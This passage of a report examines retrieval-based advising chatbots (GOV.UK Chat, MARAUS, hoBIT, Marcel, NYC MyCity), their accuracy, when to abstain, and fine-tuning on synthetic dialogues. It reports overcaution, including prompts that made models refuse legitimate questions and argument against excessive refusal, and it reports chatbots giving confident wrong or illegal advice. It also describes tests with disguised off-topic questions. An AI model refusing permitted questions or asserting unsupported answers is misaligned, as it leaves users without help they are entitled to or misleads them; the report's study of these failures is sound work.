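The same method would suit official pages. When the Canadian page changed in August 2026, a comparison with the previous copy would have shown the new amounts, and the tester could have rerun just the questions that depend on them. The tester should also keep dated copies of each page and each edition of the test, to be able to tell whether a score changed because of the model or the rule. Collecting the copies may take some manual work. Ahmed and colleagues could automatically save only 39 of the 87 official pages behind their medical questions, because the rest blocked the program or were unavailable.

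Comparing copies of a page won't reveal that it should have changed but didn't. To catch such pages, an operator can give each stored document an expiry date, which should prompt a check rather than delete the document. In January 2024 the Canadian department promised to adjust its amount every year, yet C$20,635 stayed in force for 20 months. A chatbot that deleted this figure after 12 months would have had no amount to give students in early 2025, when it was still correct.

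## How much does retrieval from official pages help?

In two studies of admissions questions, giving a model the universities' own documents removed most of its errors, but roughly one answer in ten was still wrong. Operators of public chatbots that draw on official pages report similar error rates, though they differ a good deal in what they count as wrong. Some don't count missing conditions as errors.

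### One scholarship question, step by step

Suppose a university's website has a page about its merit scholarship. One section describes the award. Another, headed "Who can apply", contains the sentence "Only students who start in September are eligible." A student asks the university's chatbot, "Can I get the merit scholarship if I join in January?"

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the website into passages, because whole pages are hard to search precisely and some are too long to give to a model. CX Today's *The UK Government is Experimenting with GenAI Chatbots* reports that an early version of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, left some questions unanswered because the relevant page was too long.

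Splitting a page can also remove context that a sentence needs. Without its heading and page title, the sentence about September could belong to any scholarship. GOV.UK Chat therefore splits pages at their headings and keeps the headings with each passage, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a post by the team that built it. *hoBIT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an advising chatbot at Korea University that puts the title, topic and keywords in front of each passage. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent RAG for Real-World University Admissions Counseling* (Nguyen-Duc, Vu Manh and colleagues, 2025) describes MARAUS, an admissions chatbot in Hanoi. It uses overlapping passages of 500 tokens, so a rule that one passage cuts in half will probably be whole in another.

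Next, a small model turns every passage into a list of numbers, called a vector (768 numbers in MARAUS). When the student's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector q, and the program compares it with the vector p of each passage:

cosine similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and lower for less similar texts. Vector search can connect "join in January" with "start in September" although the phrases share almost no words. But it will also find the sports scholarship, whose rules may read almost the same.

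Keyword search has the opposite strengths. The usual method, BM25, ranks passages by how often they contain the words of the question, and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding the exact name of a scholarship and bad at synonyms, so many systems run both searches. hoBIT merges the two rankings with a simple formula:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + keyword rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + vector rank)

A passage that ranks first in the keyword search and eighth in the vector search scores 0.0311, slightly below the 0.0317 for a passage that ranks third in both searches.

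Many systems then re-rank the top passages. MARAUS has GPT-4o mini score each passage's relevance to the question from 0 to 1, and keeps the top two. This cut irrelevant passages by 38% compared with vector search alone. Keeping only two gives the model less text to process, but if a scholarship's value, eligibility rule and deadline are in three different passages, the model won't receive them all. GOV.UK Chat instead gives each type of document a weight, so that current guidance tends to rank above less useful material.

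The program now pastes the chosen passages and the question into the model's instructions and tells it to answer only from those passages. The developers of GOV.UK Chat also tell the model to ignore its training data, but this doesn't change the model's weights, so it can still draw on what it learned in training. The model should answer no if the passages include the eligibility rule, but if the search found only the description of the award, nothing in the passages rules out a yes.

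Finally, the model cites the passages it used. MARAUS discards any answer without a citation and generates another, which guarantees that a citation exists but not that it supports the answer. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of the citations from its application helper were semantically relevant. Relevance is a fairly weak test, since the description of the merit scholarship is relevant to the January question but doesn't answer it.

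### Admissions chatbots in Hong Kong and Hanoi

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating university admission using a chatbot based on large language models*, tested retrieval with ChatGPT 3.5 on undergraduate admissions data from three universities, in the United States, Kenya and Hong Kong. Average accuracy was 41.4% for the model alone and 89.5% with retrieval, with a peak of 94.7%. On average, retrieval reduced the error rate by about four-fifths.

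That result is now mostly of historical interest. A current model probably remembers more about a large American university than ChatGPT 3.5 did, so retrieval would add less. Chen and colleagues' abstract doesn't define an accurate answer, so an answer that left out a condition may or may not have counted as accurate. The 53 high school students who tried the chatbot were generally positive about it, but applicants would have difficulty noticing a missing condition.

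The paper on MARAUS is more explicit, but the 92% accuracy and 1.45% hallucination rate in its abstract come from different tests. The hallucination rate comes from a trial of 100 questions for which the University of Transport Technology had supplied the answers. The model alone had a rate of 15%. Retrieval with re-ranking reduced this to 6%, and the full system, which combines keyword and vector search, reduced it to 1.45%. Recall rose from 0.65 to 0.89.

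A rate of 1.45% can't be a share of 100 answers, because that would be a whole-number percentage. The team may have counted smaller units or averaged several runs. Either way, 100 questions are too few to establish a rate this low. If two answers in 100 were bad, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

The 92% is an average over two weeks of real use in the summer of 2025. Members of the team read all 6,079 questions and answers, and found that between 87% and 94% of each day's answers were correct. Nearly 500 answers were wrong in total. The university usually has fewer than ten admissions officers to handle its busiest weeks.

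Nguyen-Duc and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is relevant and contains no incorrect information, even if it is incomplete. The average reply was only 60 tokens long, which leaves little room for exceptions, so checking for omissions could well lower the share counted as correct. The graders were co-authors of the paper, and they don't report how closely they agreed with each other.

Besides retrieval, MARAUS added a separate component for calculating applicants' points. Applicants often ask how many points they have once the bonuses for their region and priority group are included. A retrieved passage can give the size of each bonus but not the applicant's total, so the component extracts the numbers and calculates it. Nobody ran the model without retrieval during the two weeks, so the 92% doesn't measure how much each part contributed. Neither study included fine-tuning, but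 a four-way test at the Higher School of Economics compares it with retrieval.

### Adding the student's profile to the search

At Korea University's college of informatics, the right answer to a question about required courses depends on the student's department, type of major and year of admission. The documents for different groups are so similar that an ordinary search often returns the wrong one. The existing hoBIT chatbot matches questions to prewritten answers. Kim and colleagues designed a replacement that considers the student's profile. Marcel, an earlier university chatbot, doesn't explicitly do this.

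The team first had a language model label every passage with the students it applies to, by department, type of major, year of study, admission year and student status. When a student asks a question, the program works out which of these details matter and asks only for the missing ones. For a scholarship question in the team's demonstration, it needed only the student's status. The program then adds the details to the search text and removes passages meant for other students. If the remaining passages depend on a detail the student hasn't given, it asks again and repeats the search. This happened for 24.3% of questions.

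For the main test, the team generated 1,800 questions about 60 invented students and left the students' details out of the wording. Each question had one correct source, and the table shows how often it appeared in the top ten results.

| Search method | Profile not given | Full profile given |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 27% | 62% |
| Vector | 5% | 87% |
| Keyword and vector | 15% | 84% |
| hoBIT with profile labels | 78% | 98% |

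In the middle column, hoBIT could ask for the missing details and the other methods could not, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. The last column is a better test of the labels, and hoBIT's advantage there is much smaller. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing who is asking, since the plain vector search went from nearly useless to quite good once it had the same information.

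Re-ranking helped in Hanoi but lowered hoBIT's score from 78% to 69%. The re-ranking model ignored the profile labels, so it presumably moved well-worded passages meant for other students back up the list.

Kim and colleagues score the answers themselves with a measure they call grounded correctness:

grounded correctness = √(answer correctness × source match)

Two LLM judges grade the answer's correctness. Source match is 1 if the answer cites the right source, 0.5 if the search found the source but the answer doesn't cite it, and 0 if the search didn't find it. hoBIT scored 0.625 when it had to ask for details, compared with 0.425 for the best other method. It scored 0.676 with the full profile.

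The score of 0.676 is surprisingly low, given that the right source was in the top ten for 98% of those questions. Source match averaged 0.847 in that test, so flawless answers would have scored at least that much. The rest of the loss must come from answers that the judges marked wrong or incomplete, often when the right passage was available. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the answers, is small and old, and a newer model might use the passages better. GPT-4o mini was also one of the two judges, so the scores may be too generous. For questions that only asked the chatbot to confirm something, the judges checked only the yes or no.

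A separate test included 100 scholarship questions. On average, 64% of the top three passages were relevant to the question, and the answers scored 0.93 for completeness. But the judges assessed completeness against the passages that the search had found, so if the search missed a condition of the scholarship, leaving it out of the answer did not lower the score.

hoBIT also relies on students to describe themselves correctly. One who enters the wrong admission year will get the rules for another year, with a genuine citation. All these results come from tests, since the new version had not yet replaced the old one.

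### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat covers all British government guidance, including visas, and is the best-documented public chatbot of this kind. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government's website, built it. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), the technology department's official record of the design, describes a website of more than 700,000 pages. A filter removes pages that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, leaving about 100,000, which the program splits into some 700,000 passages. Whenever the government publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the search index. This should prevent most of the stale copies that caused problems for the Los Angeles colleges' chatbot.

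A Claude model first sorts each message into types such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer. For the last type, the program runs a vector search and the model writes an answer with links to the pages it used. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the chatbot is supposed to give a partial answer. A language model then blocks answers that amount to advice or fall short in tone or quality. The whole process takes 10.7 seconds on average.

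The GDS describes its two public chatbot pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the website. That pilot began on 7 November 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. In October 2025, the second pilot put the chatbot in the government's phone app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. By then the chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

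Subject experts and automated tools rated GOV.UK Chat's answers. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The rule in Hanoi was less strict because an incomplete answer could pass, so GOV.UK Chat's 90% may represent better answers than MARAUS's 92%.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that its chatbot's accuracy rose from 76%, its "earliest benchmark", to 90% across all topics. This 14-point rise reflects the combined effect of changes to the model, the search, the instructions and the way the chatbot handles questions. It doesn't show how much retrieval itself helps, because the chatbot drew on the website's published pages from the start, as GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes. The starting point is also uncertain.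 In November 2024 a minister gave the accuracy in the first user test, a year earlier, as 80%, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 76% may come from a different set of questions.

The accuracy figure covers only the questions that GOV.UK Chat answers, which are 88% of those within its scope. This rate reflects a change after the website pilot, when the team let the chatbot ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. If 90% of its answers are accurate, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

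The GDS does not state what the 90% is a share of. It is unlikely to be a share of all 100 questions, because only 88 got an answer and the raters would have had to count some refusals as accurate. The figures of 79, 9 and 12 also hold only if both percentages describe the same version of the chatbot and a similar mix of questions. The GDS gives no separate figure for visas, although people asked about them in the pilots.

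GOV.UK Chat became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and performance stayed at the level of the recent pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

### What outside testers found

Britain's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tried GOV.UK Chat the month it launched. The group asked about tax rather than visas, but rules with conditions make both subjects difficult. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes three of the answers.

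The chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold when asked whether £5,000 in bank interest meant filing a tax return, and added that other circumstances could still require one. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it wrongly answered that no capital gains tax would arise. The law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

For the third question, the testers said they had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to pay back their winter fuel payment, a heating benefit. The chatbot answered "No". But repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, and a pensioner may have other income. The reply then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have been in much the same position as the couple bound for Puerto Rico.

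LITRG concluded that accuracy on its questions was below 90%, but it doesn't give an exact figure or the number of questions, and it acknowledges that its sample was small. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle also found misleading answers about capital gains tax, and about who qualifies for tax-free childcare.

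In *Government launches AI chatbot* (2026), a writer for the British consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot what taxes a new landlord has to pay. It gave the tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline correctly, but didn't mention Making Tax Digital, a scheme that since April 2026 has applied to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When the writer asked about the scheme by name, which a landlord who had never heard of it couldn't do, the chatbot gave a detailed answer with the thresholds and dates. So the guidance was in the knowledge base, and either the search for the landlord question didn't find it or the model left it out.

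Which? also found that the chatbot repeatedly declined to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the writer rephrased the question. This was at least partly intentional, because its designers don't want it to give financial advice.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York's MyCity chatbot, which opened to business owners in autumn 2023, drew on official sources but still recommended illegal conduct. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists answers from the outlet's 2024 tests, including that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. The chatbot also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

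Public information about the chatbot's design is consistent with a retrieval system but does not prove that it was one. The New York City Mayor's Office promised that the chatbot would provide information from more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages (*Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*). The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and in 2024 a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was working to make its answers "accurate and grounded on the city's official documentation" (quoted in Fortune, *New York City AI chatbot telling businesses to break law*, 2024). None of this explains how the program chose passages or whether its instructions limited the model to them.

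In its answer about tips, the chatbot correctly described the city's rules on reporting them and attributed those rules to the city's payroll and tip reporting information, according to Futurism's *Fight City Hall*. That information covers how to report tips, not who may keep them. The chatbot may have found a page on the right subject that lacked the deciding rule, and given a plausible yes without it.

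The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. It also told users to double-check answers using the links provided, as THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports. By 2025 the more visible problem was missing answers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* MyCity system (2025) cites the city's own review, in which the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered.

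The auditors also found that small changes in wording could change the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". Even "NYC" and "nyc" could lead to different responses. The auditors point out that this could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language. If a university's chatbot behaved the same way, that would include many international students. Identical questions could also get different responses. When asked the same question about business waste twice, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a full answer.

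City officials put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%, but the auditors found that the officials had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Dividing by the number of questions gives an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. GOV.UK Chat's 90% falls within that range, but the two operators judged answers by different standards, so the chatbots may not be equally good.

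User feedback is also inconclusive. Of the 70 people who rated answers in July and August 2025, 50 were dissatisfied. The city instead counted complaints as a share of all responses, which gave about 2%. People who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, while those who don't may be satisfied, indifferent or unaware that the answer was wrong. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it would save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

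### Where the remaining errors come from

An operator can narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by looking at the passages the model received. If the deciding rule isn't there, either the search failed or the rule was never in the knowledge base. For example, GOV.UK Chat doesn't use the tax authority's detailed manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), so it can't find a condition that appears only in them. Better searching wouldn't help there, though it might have helped the landlord.

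Follow-up questions are a common reason for a failed search. Suppose the student who asked about the merit scholarship then writes, "And if I start in September?" A search for those words alone will probably find term dates, because only the earlier message mentions the scholarship. A model can rewrite the follow-up as a complete question before the search, but the rewriting can introduce mistakes. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues single out multi-turn conversations and ambiguous questions in their account of wrong answers, though they don't give the number of errors for each.

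If the retrieved passages include the rule and the answer is still wrong, the model has misread the rule or applied it without knowing enough about the person. This seems to have happened with the winter fuel payment. The model apparently had the rule, since its answer mentioned the income threshold, but it treated the pension as the person's whole income. hoBIT's approach of asking for missing details would suit such questions. Asking whether the person had any other taxable income would have been a better first response than "No".

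Exact figures also cause trouble. *RMUTTOBot*, a paper about an admissions chatbot at a Thai university, describes "critical failures" when ordinary retrieval from web pages and PDFs handles precise university data that keep changing. For figures such as fees and cut-off scores, looking up the value in a database may be safer than having a model find it in a paragraph.

Two official documents can also disagree. Staff at the university in Hanoi had been giving inconsistent answers because the documents in their shared folder were not all the same version. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues drew part of MARAUS's material from the university's Google Drive, so the chatbot could give inconsistent answers too unless somebody removed the old versions. hoBIT favors newer notices by halving a notice's recency score every 90 days. This works when a new notice replaces an old one, but less well for a scholarship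 rule that a university announced a year ago and never changed, because the rule would have only about 6% of its original recency score.

Retrieval does not prevent errors when the source is wrong, as the Puerto Rico tourism site was about visas and the Canadian government's page was about a start date. A user who clicked the chatbot's link to check the answer would find the same mistake.

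## When should the system decline to answer?

A chatbot that draws on official pages will still get questions that those pages do not answer. It can guess or abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks enough support. The better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The answer-or-abstain rule

Suppose a correct answer is worth B to a student, a wrong one costs L, and a referral to the admissions office is worth zero. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it is worth on average:

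p × B − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than the referral, when:

p > L ÷ (L + B)

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 × B | 50% |
| 3 × B | 75% |
| 9 × B | 90% |
| 20 × B | 95% |
| 100 × B | 99% |

If a chatbot gives a student the wrong meeting point for a campus tour, the student loses an hour and can join another tour. L is close to B, so the chatbot should answer even if it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A student who gets a wrong answer about whether they may stay in the country could lose their legal status, so an L of 20 times B may be too low. With a single threshold for both questions, the chatbot would decline too many tour questions or answer too many visa questions.

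The threshold can also depend on which answer the chatbot is about to give. A false "you need no visa" usually does more harm than a false "you need one", which the traveller will probably discover when they apply. For scholarships, a false "you are ineligible" is often the more harmful error, because a student who believes it won't apply.

Nobody seems to have measured B and L for such questions, but even rough guesses are informative. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and about 90% of its answers are accurate. At that accuracy, answering does more good than harm on average only if a wrong answer costs less than nine times what a right one gains. (Many of its failures are partial answers, which may cost less than false ones.)

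### What the student does after a refusal

A referral is rarely worth exactly zero. If it is worth R, the chatbot should answer when p > (L + R) ÷ (L + B). If a good adviser replies promptly, R is positive and the threshold rises. But a student who asks at midnight before a deadline may turn to a forum instead. If the forum is right with probability q and the student acts on its answer, R equals q × B − (1 − q) × L. The rule then reduces to p > q, meaning the chatbot should answer when it is more likely than the forum to be right.

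The chatbot should answer whenever it is more reliable than the source the student would otherwise use, however high the stakes. If it withholds an answer that is 85% likely to be right and the student instead follows a forum post that is 70% likely to be right, the refusal doubles the risk of error from 15% to 30%.

This is a strong argument against excessive caution, but it assumes that students treat a forum post and the university's own chatbot alike. They may be more likely to check the forum post, and they may take a refusal as a sign that the question needs care.

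It would help to know what students actually do after a refusal, but none of the chatbot trials described here followed them.

### Why stated confidence is not enough

The easiest way to get a value for p in this rule is to ask the model how confident it is. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its probabilities were far too high, though they tended to be higher for the problems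 it did settle. They were therefore of some use for ranking problems, but could not be used directly in a rule for when to decline.

Operators can't subtract a fixed amount from a model's stated confidence either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. Mathematics and multiple-choice questions also don't closely resemble visa advice.

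*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, attributes part of the problem to the usual tests. Most of them mark a declined question as wrong, so a guess can only help a model's score. This may be one reason models hardly ever declined on CitizenQuery-UK. In the paper's own test, four leading models were also given obscure factual questions and told the penalty for an error. When the penalty was three or nine times the credit for a correct answer, all four scored lower than if they had declined every question.

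In one simple check, the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, in the version without a stated penalty, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions and correct ones from 71% to 61%. By the rule above, answering with the check is worthwhile as long as an error does less than about seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good, compared with two and a half times without it. That is an improvement, but not enough for a question about legal status. The check would also miss an outdated fee that the model gives both times.

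Setting the cut-off from measured errors is more reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that works with any uncertainty score. The operator collects questions with known answers, measures the error rate among answers that pass each possible cut-off, and adds a margin for chance. The operator then picks the most permissive cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen limit. The operator needs about 60 test answers to support a 5% limit, even if all of them are right.

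The limit holds only while new questions resemble the test questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker to decide which of a model's answers to release. On trivia questions like those used to train the checker, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the system scored worse than it would have by declining every question. A university that sets its threshold using tuition questions therefore shouldn't assume that the same threshold will work for visa questions.

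### When the search finds no answer

A chatbot that retrieves passages could in principle ignore its confidence and answer only if those passages contain the rule. This is hard because a search engine returns the closest passages it has, even when none of them answers the question.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 fairly small models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions they should have declined, and refused up to 29.7% of those the documents did answer. Phi-4, the best at declining, wrongly refused 18.3% of the answerable questions.

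Pages that come close to answering a question are especially risky, such as an admissions page that requires proof of English but doesn't give the minimum score. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied a similar gap in medicine, using pages that named a family of diseases when the question asked for one disease. Three models declined to answer 13.8 percentage points less often, on average, with these pages than with pages that mentioned neither the family nor the disease. About half of the extra answers were wrong. Explicitly telling the models to abstain when a page named only the broad category did not solve the problem.

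Knowing when to decline is harder still with an outdated page, because the page does contain an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) mixed one passage containing a plausible false answer with four containing no answer, and found that instructions to abstain failed in small models.

A system can also decline when it could have answered correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model told to answer only from the passages it was given. When those passages were true but irrelevant, the model declined in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer correctly without any documents. This is unhelpful for trivia, but it may be what the operator wants for visa rules, since an answer from memory could be out of date.

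### Marburg University's admissions assistant

Marcel is a chatbot for applicants to Marburg University's master's programme in data science. In *Marcel* (2025), Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues tested the chatbot on 95 questions from students' emails to the university's support offices. Its knowledge base of 249 web pages contained answers to 76 of them. One of the other 19 asked whether an applicant could defer admission if their visa arrived too late. The reference answer was yes, once and under certain conditions, but the pages did not include this.

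To find the right page, Marcel compares the student's question with a list of 36 common questions that the team drew up with university staff, each linked to the pages that answer it. The program combines this match with an ordinary keyword search. Trienes and colleagues measured the effect with mean reciprocal rank, which gives a search 1 if the first relevant page is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores over all questions. The average rose from 0.40 for combined keyword and vector search to 0.70 with the question list. The list may suit these emails unusually well, since both reflect what applicants ask the same university. Staff also have to keep it up to date.

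The team also measured selectivity, the share of replies in which the system correctly chooses between answering and declining. For N questions with M replies each (here M was 3):

selectivity = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ [(1 ÷ M) × Σⱼ 1(aᵢⱼ = yᵢ)]

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if reply j to question i attempts an answer and 0 if it declines, and yᵢ is 1 if the knowledge base can answer question i and 0 if it can't. The term 1(aᵢⱼ = yᵢ) is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Selectivity doesn't measure whether an attempted answer is correct, so a model could get all 76 answerable questions wrong and still score 1.

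In the table, the last column combines the two groups of questions, and the last row shows what a chatbot that never declines would score.

| Model | 76 answerable | 19 unanswerable | All 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ideal retrieval | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Always answers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The combined score is nearly useless here, because a system that never declines would score 0.80. The separate scores are more informative, but the 0.68 is based on only 19 unanswerable questions, so its margin of error is about 0.2.

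Under ideal retrieval, the model receives exactly the relevant pages. An unanswerable question has none, so Gemma presumably received no documents. Declining is easier in that case than with five pages that seem relevant but don't contain the answer. The rise from 0.68 to 0.93 therefore suggests that irrelevant pages make the model more likely to answer when it should decline. A real search engine would achieve the same only if it could detect that it had found nothing useful.

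Llama 3.1 8B looks excellent on the unanswerable questions, mostly because it declines so often. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If every attempt at an answerable question is right and every attempt at an unanswerable one is wrong, Gemma with ordinary retrieval gives about 67 right answers and 6 wrong ones, while Llama gives 33 and 2. Llama is then the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about eight times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does 20 times as much, both models do worse than referring all 95 students to staff. The assumption also favors Llama, since the retrieved pages supported only 54% of the claims in its answers to answerable questions, compared with 71% for Gemma.

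Marcel's live trial ran for two weeks at the end of the admissions cycle, and 27 users exchanged 358 messages with the chatbot in 40 conversations. Trienes and colleagues report no accuracy figure, and so few self-selected users could not have given a precise one, but the examples are still useful. In one conversation, Marcel declined to say whether an applicant could submit an English test result after the deadline, which pointed to a gap in the website or the knowledge base. In another, it said that the required level of English depended on the circumstances. When the user asked which circumstances, it replied with information about moving into an apartment.

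### Asking, answering in part and referring

The best reply to that user might have been a question, like those hoBIT asks when it is missing details about a student.

A clarifying question can raise the chance that an answer is correct above the threshold for giving it. Suppose that one in ten Spanish travellers asking about Puerto Rico has been to Cuba since January 2021 or plans to stay more than 90 days. A chatbot that tells everyone they need an ESTA but no visa is right for 90% of them, which is too low if the threshold is 95%. Asking about those two facts takes only a few seconds and lets the chatbot give each group the right answer. If a rule has too many conditions to ask about, the chatbot can state them in its answer and let travellers check which apply.

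An industrial engineer asked Marcel about eligibility and mentioned that about half of their courses were relevant. Marcel quoted the required credits in computer science and mathematics and answered that the applicant might be eligible. Trienes and colleagues suggest that it could have asked for the course contents, but they warn that matching courses to requirements carries a high risk of unsupported conclusions. A referral may be safer for that step.

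Many questions have several parts, and the rule can apply to each part separately. If a student asks how much money to show for a study permit and whether a scholarship counts towards it, and the retrieved page gives only the amount, the chatbot can state the amount and add that the page does not cover scholarships. Skipping the scholarship question without saying so would be an omission. The usual right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for a partial answer that states what is missing, or for a clarifying question.

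A referral should tell the student which office can decide the matter and what to send it. Marcel's replies about late test results contained only an apology for having no information. Even a good referral helps only if staff have time to answer before the deadline.

### Refusing a whole subject

Operators can avoid estimating probabilities by putting some subjects off limits. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote instructions for 21 imaginary assistants, including EnrollBot, which helps students with enrolment steps, deadlines and documents. It must not give visa advice or guarantee admission or scholarships. If a student asks how to fill out a visa application, it should decline and refer them to the official immigration website or the university's international student office.

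The team tested each assistant on 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 outside it. They also asked the outside questions in a form disguised as part of the assistant's normal work. The table gives average results in English across all 21 assistants.

| Model | Answered in-scope questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
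| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These figures probably make the task look easier than it is for an enrolment adviser, at least for plain questions. They came from exams in academic subjects such as anatomy and chemistry, not enrolment. A student who asks whether a late visa affects their place is asking about both enrolment and immigration, and the test doesn't measure how well models handle that overlap.

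Stricter instructions can also make a system refuse legitimate questions. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user's message to focus on the assistant's original instructions. This worked very well for Llama 3.3 70B. It raised refusals of disguised questions to 85.4%, and the model still answered 98.3% of in-scope ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 56.6% of in-scope questions with the reminder, down from 96.7%. The drop can be even larger in other languages. In Hindi, the share of in-scope questions that a Mistral model answered fell from 66.6% to 18.6%, so a university that tested the reminder only in English could leave most legitimate questions from its Hindi-speaking applicants unanswered.

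## What happens when a model is trained on synthetic advising dialogues?

A university without an archive of advising conversations can have a large language model write some, then fine-tune a smaller model on them. The smaller model answers from its weights, without an official page in its prompt. In the best-documented trial on study-abroad questions, the model's answers after fine-tuning resembled the training conversations more closely but were less accurate.

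### From template to adapter

Synthetic advising dialogues start from templates, which are questions with gaps, such as "How do I apply for [degree] at [university]?" A program fills the gaps from lists and prompts a large model to write a conversation between a student and an adviser about each completed question. Hosen (2025), in *A LoRA-Based Approach to Fine-Tuning LLMs for Educational Guidance*, used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write 2,676 of these dialogues about applications, visas, housing and scholarships. They averaged about five turns, with adviser replies of 100 to 300 words. The process included no check that the degrees existed or that the answers were true.

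The smaller model, Mistral 7B, then trains on this text to give higher probabilities to the tokens that Gemini wrote. The loss measures progress over N tokens:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(the token Gemini wrote)

Hosen's training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.34, which means the typical probability the model gave to the next token in Gemini's text rose from about 36% to 71%. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, so training on a fluent conversation about a scholarship that doesn't exist can lower it as much as training on an accurate one.

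Adjusting all seven billion weights takes more memory than a cheap graphics processor has. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights form large tables, and for each table W that the developer selects, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 16, the value in the first version of Hosen's paper, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as W. The constant α scales the addition. The trained numbers, called an adapter, fit in a small file that the operator loads on top of the original model or merges into it.

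### Why small institutions want it

The main attraction of training on synthetic dialogues is the low cost. Hosen trained the adviser in two free online sessions of about five and a half hours each, on processors with 16 gigabytes of memory, and carried over only the adapter between sessions. Shportun spent $29 on the immigration model: $18 for Claude to write the questions and answers, $10 for training and $1 for storage.

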